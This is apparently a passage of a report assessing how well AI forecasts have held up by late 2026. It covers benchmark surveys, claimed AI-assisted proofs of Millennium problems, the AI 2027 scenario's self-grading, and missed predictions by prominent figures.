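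Other forecasters did well, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey from around the start of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were too low for computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%) and for Cybench, a hacking test (by 20 points), but roughly right for AI research and software tasks.

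They had some luck with timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. The accurate median therefore came partly from people who already knew o3's score. Most of Todd's panel also knew about o3, yet months later they expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. People who volunteer for a survey on AI benchmarks probably follow them more closely than members of a broad panel do.

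### Mathematics

The worst miss was in mathematics, where the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to be able to solve a famous open problem around 2054. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, defines this milestone. Given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, AI must "solve one without more input from humans". The milestone counts as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to.

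*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers in that round expected machines to take 27 years to reach this mathematics milestone and 17 years to be able to install the wiring in a new house. There are now several plausible claims that AI has reached the mathematics milestone, but nobody seems to have built a robot that can wire a house. The researchers therefore got the order wrong as well as the date, so moving all their other forecasts earlier by the same amount wouldn't correct them.

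Todd did little better, having given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

This was the latest reported status of the main claims by early December 2026:

| Problem | Who claimed it, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|
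| Navier–Stokes (whether the equations for fluid flow can break down) | OpenAI, 8 September | Appears correct, but vetting is incomplete |
| Kakeya conjecture, in any number of dimensions | OpenAI, 26 October | Proof released for experts to study |
| Exponential time hypothesis (a disproof) | OpenAI and Anthropic, 26 October | Under independent review |
| Yang–Mills, existence half only | OpenAI, 26 October | A committee of five physicists is satisfied |
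| Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, 20 November | Outside groups have certified the computer proof |
| A stronger Navier–Stokes result | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November | No confirmed outside check |

Most of these claims rely on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean can't check whether the statement being proved is the problem mathematicians care about, so people have to do that separately.

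The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, has the strongest confirmation. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) jointly quotes the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its library of mathematics. A day after the announcement, they certified both the statement of the hypothesis and the proof. This provides the outside confirmation of the statement that Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported was still missing. The certification covers the classical hypothesis but not the generalised version that Alpöge also claims, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

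Nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof yet. Zvi reports that it originally ran to 17.4 million lines and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium problem, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

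Alpöge also chose the approach and steered Claude towards it, so his proof may not meet the survey's condition of no further human input. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes its proof to an internal AI system, which fits the condition better, but that proof is less well confirmed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In late November, mathematicians still considered the result probably correct but not fully vetted, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

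For Yang–Mills, a theory that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, OpenAI claims only half of the prize problem. Its committee checked that the Lean code matched that half, but OpenAI hasn't released the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Two of the computer scientists helping to organise the review of the exponential time hypothesis originally proposed it (The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) interviews them). The November Navier–Stokes paper depends on a numerical certificate that was still unreleased when the paper was announced.

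It is very likely that at least one of these claims will hold up and that the proof needed little enough human help to count against the 2054 forecast. The implications of that error for other abilities are much less clear. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that the skill needed for such proofs may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

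### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, twice. In early 2026, it estimated that measurable progress during 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

If both grades cover everything since the scenario came out in April 2025, progress must have sped up between them. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the first nine months covered about six months of the scenario. At 80%, the first sixteen and a half months covered about thirteen. The seven and a half months between the grades therefore covered about seven, which is close to the scenario's own pace. Using the ends of the second grade's 70–90% range instead of 80% puts progress in that period at 76% to 120% of the scenario's pace.

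The grade also depends on what counts as the prediction. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model at the scenario's speed. But the graph published with the scenario contained an error, and the time horizon was growing only 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted. A critic could fairly insist on using the published graph, since that is what readers saw.

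The record of *AI 2027* is very uneven, so a single grade of 70–90% is misleading. The scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that its fictional leading company would have $18 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. For September 2026 it projected $38 billion, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion, according to Todd. But according to Naam's analysis of OpenAI's data, it was more than a hundred times too high on the length of real research tasks that agents complete reliably.

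At that pace, the superhuman AI researcher that appears in the scenario in September 2027 would arrive between December 2027 and September 2028. This assumes that the pace stays constant relative to the scenario. In the scenario, AI increasingly speeds up AI research, so a small early shortfall could lead to a much longer delay, or a late start could still be followed by rapid progress.

### Predictions that came too early

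AI Forecast Ledger tracks prominent predictions and had settled five of them by September 2026. One came true, and the other four failed because progress was slower than predicted.

One of the four was Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger cites figures showing that the number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. These figures test his career advice, not his claim that AI would soon read scans better than radiologists. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

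In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". He didn't say how to test this, but it is hard to think of a test that the models of December 2025 would have passed. Three months later, the best of those models scored 0.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, all of which people could solve. Musk has since given a later date.

Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve. This was clearly wrong across the software industry. At Anthropic, it depends on how one counts. Amodei said in October 2025 that the 90% figure was already true inside the company, but Anthropic later put Claude's share of its merged code at just over 80% in May 2026 and above 90% in September. On those later figures, his 90% forecast came true up to a year late at one company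 unusually keen on AI, which fits Todd's rule of six to eighteen months.

Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The ledger lists this as a miss too.

A tally of hits and misses counts a forecast that was six months early the same as one that was thirty years early, which is partly why company leaders' forecasts seem much worse in the ledger than in Todd's assessment. It also ignores the probabilities forecasters gave. The ledger's one hit is Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano about the Olympiad gold medal. Yudkowsky had given AI at least a 16% chance of winning it, and Christiano at most 8%. The result is evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by a factor of about two, although neither had thought it likely.

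### How much a good record is worth

Recent forecasts mostly underestimated how fast AI benchmark scores and revenue would rise. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. An analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, similarly found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

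Correct forecasts about the economy are weak evidence for either camp, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both have predicted an ordinary economy in 2026. Predicting no visible change is also easy while a technology is new, and the same forecast will be wrong in whichever year the change comes.

The benchmark results are better evidence for early AGI, but still weak. Suppose someone gives the early camp a 20% chance of being right, then sees a result that was twice as likely on the early view as on the late one. She should raise that chance to 33%. Three such results would raise it to 67% if they were independent, but the results in Todd's table aren't. Much the same advances in training raised scores on mathematics, programming and long software tasks, so together they count for little more than one result.

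Many people with late dates also base them on robots, reliability or cost, which these benchmarks don't test. Fast progress on FrontierMath was almost as likely under their view as under the early one. The missed forecasts count most against people who gave late dates because they expected software progress to slow soon, as the LEAP experts seemed to when they forecast time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's review of the 2022 tournament found no link between forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

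Some forecasts can never be scored. The *State of AI Report*, an annual industry review, gave "AGI 2027" without a definition. Some researchers in the Cybernews poll already thought AGI existed, so whatever has happened by the end of 2027, some people will be able to call that forecast correct and others wrong. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects forecasts and their outcomes, notes that "AGI" becomes a less useful term over time, which makes it more important to state predictions in a checkable form.

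Even a carefully defined forecast may be hard to check. Whether a superhuman AI researcher has arrived depends on whether a company would rather rely on AI or human researchers. Only the company could say, and it might have commercial reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet.
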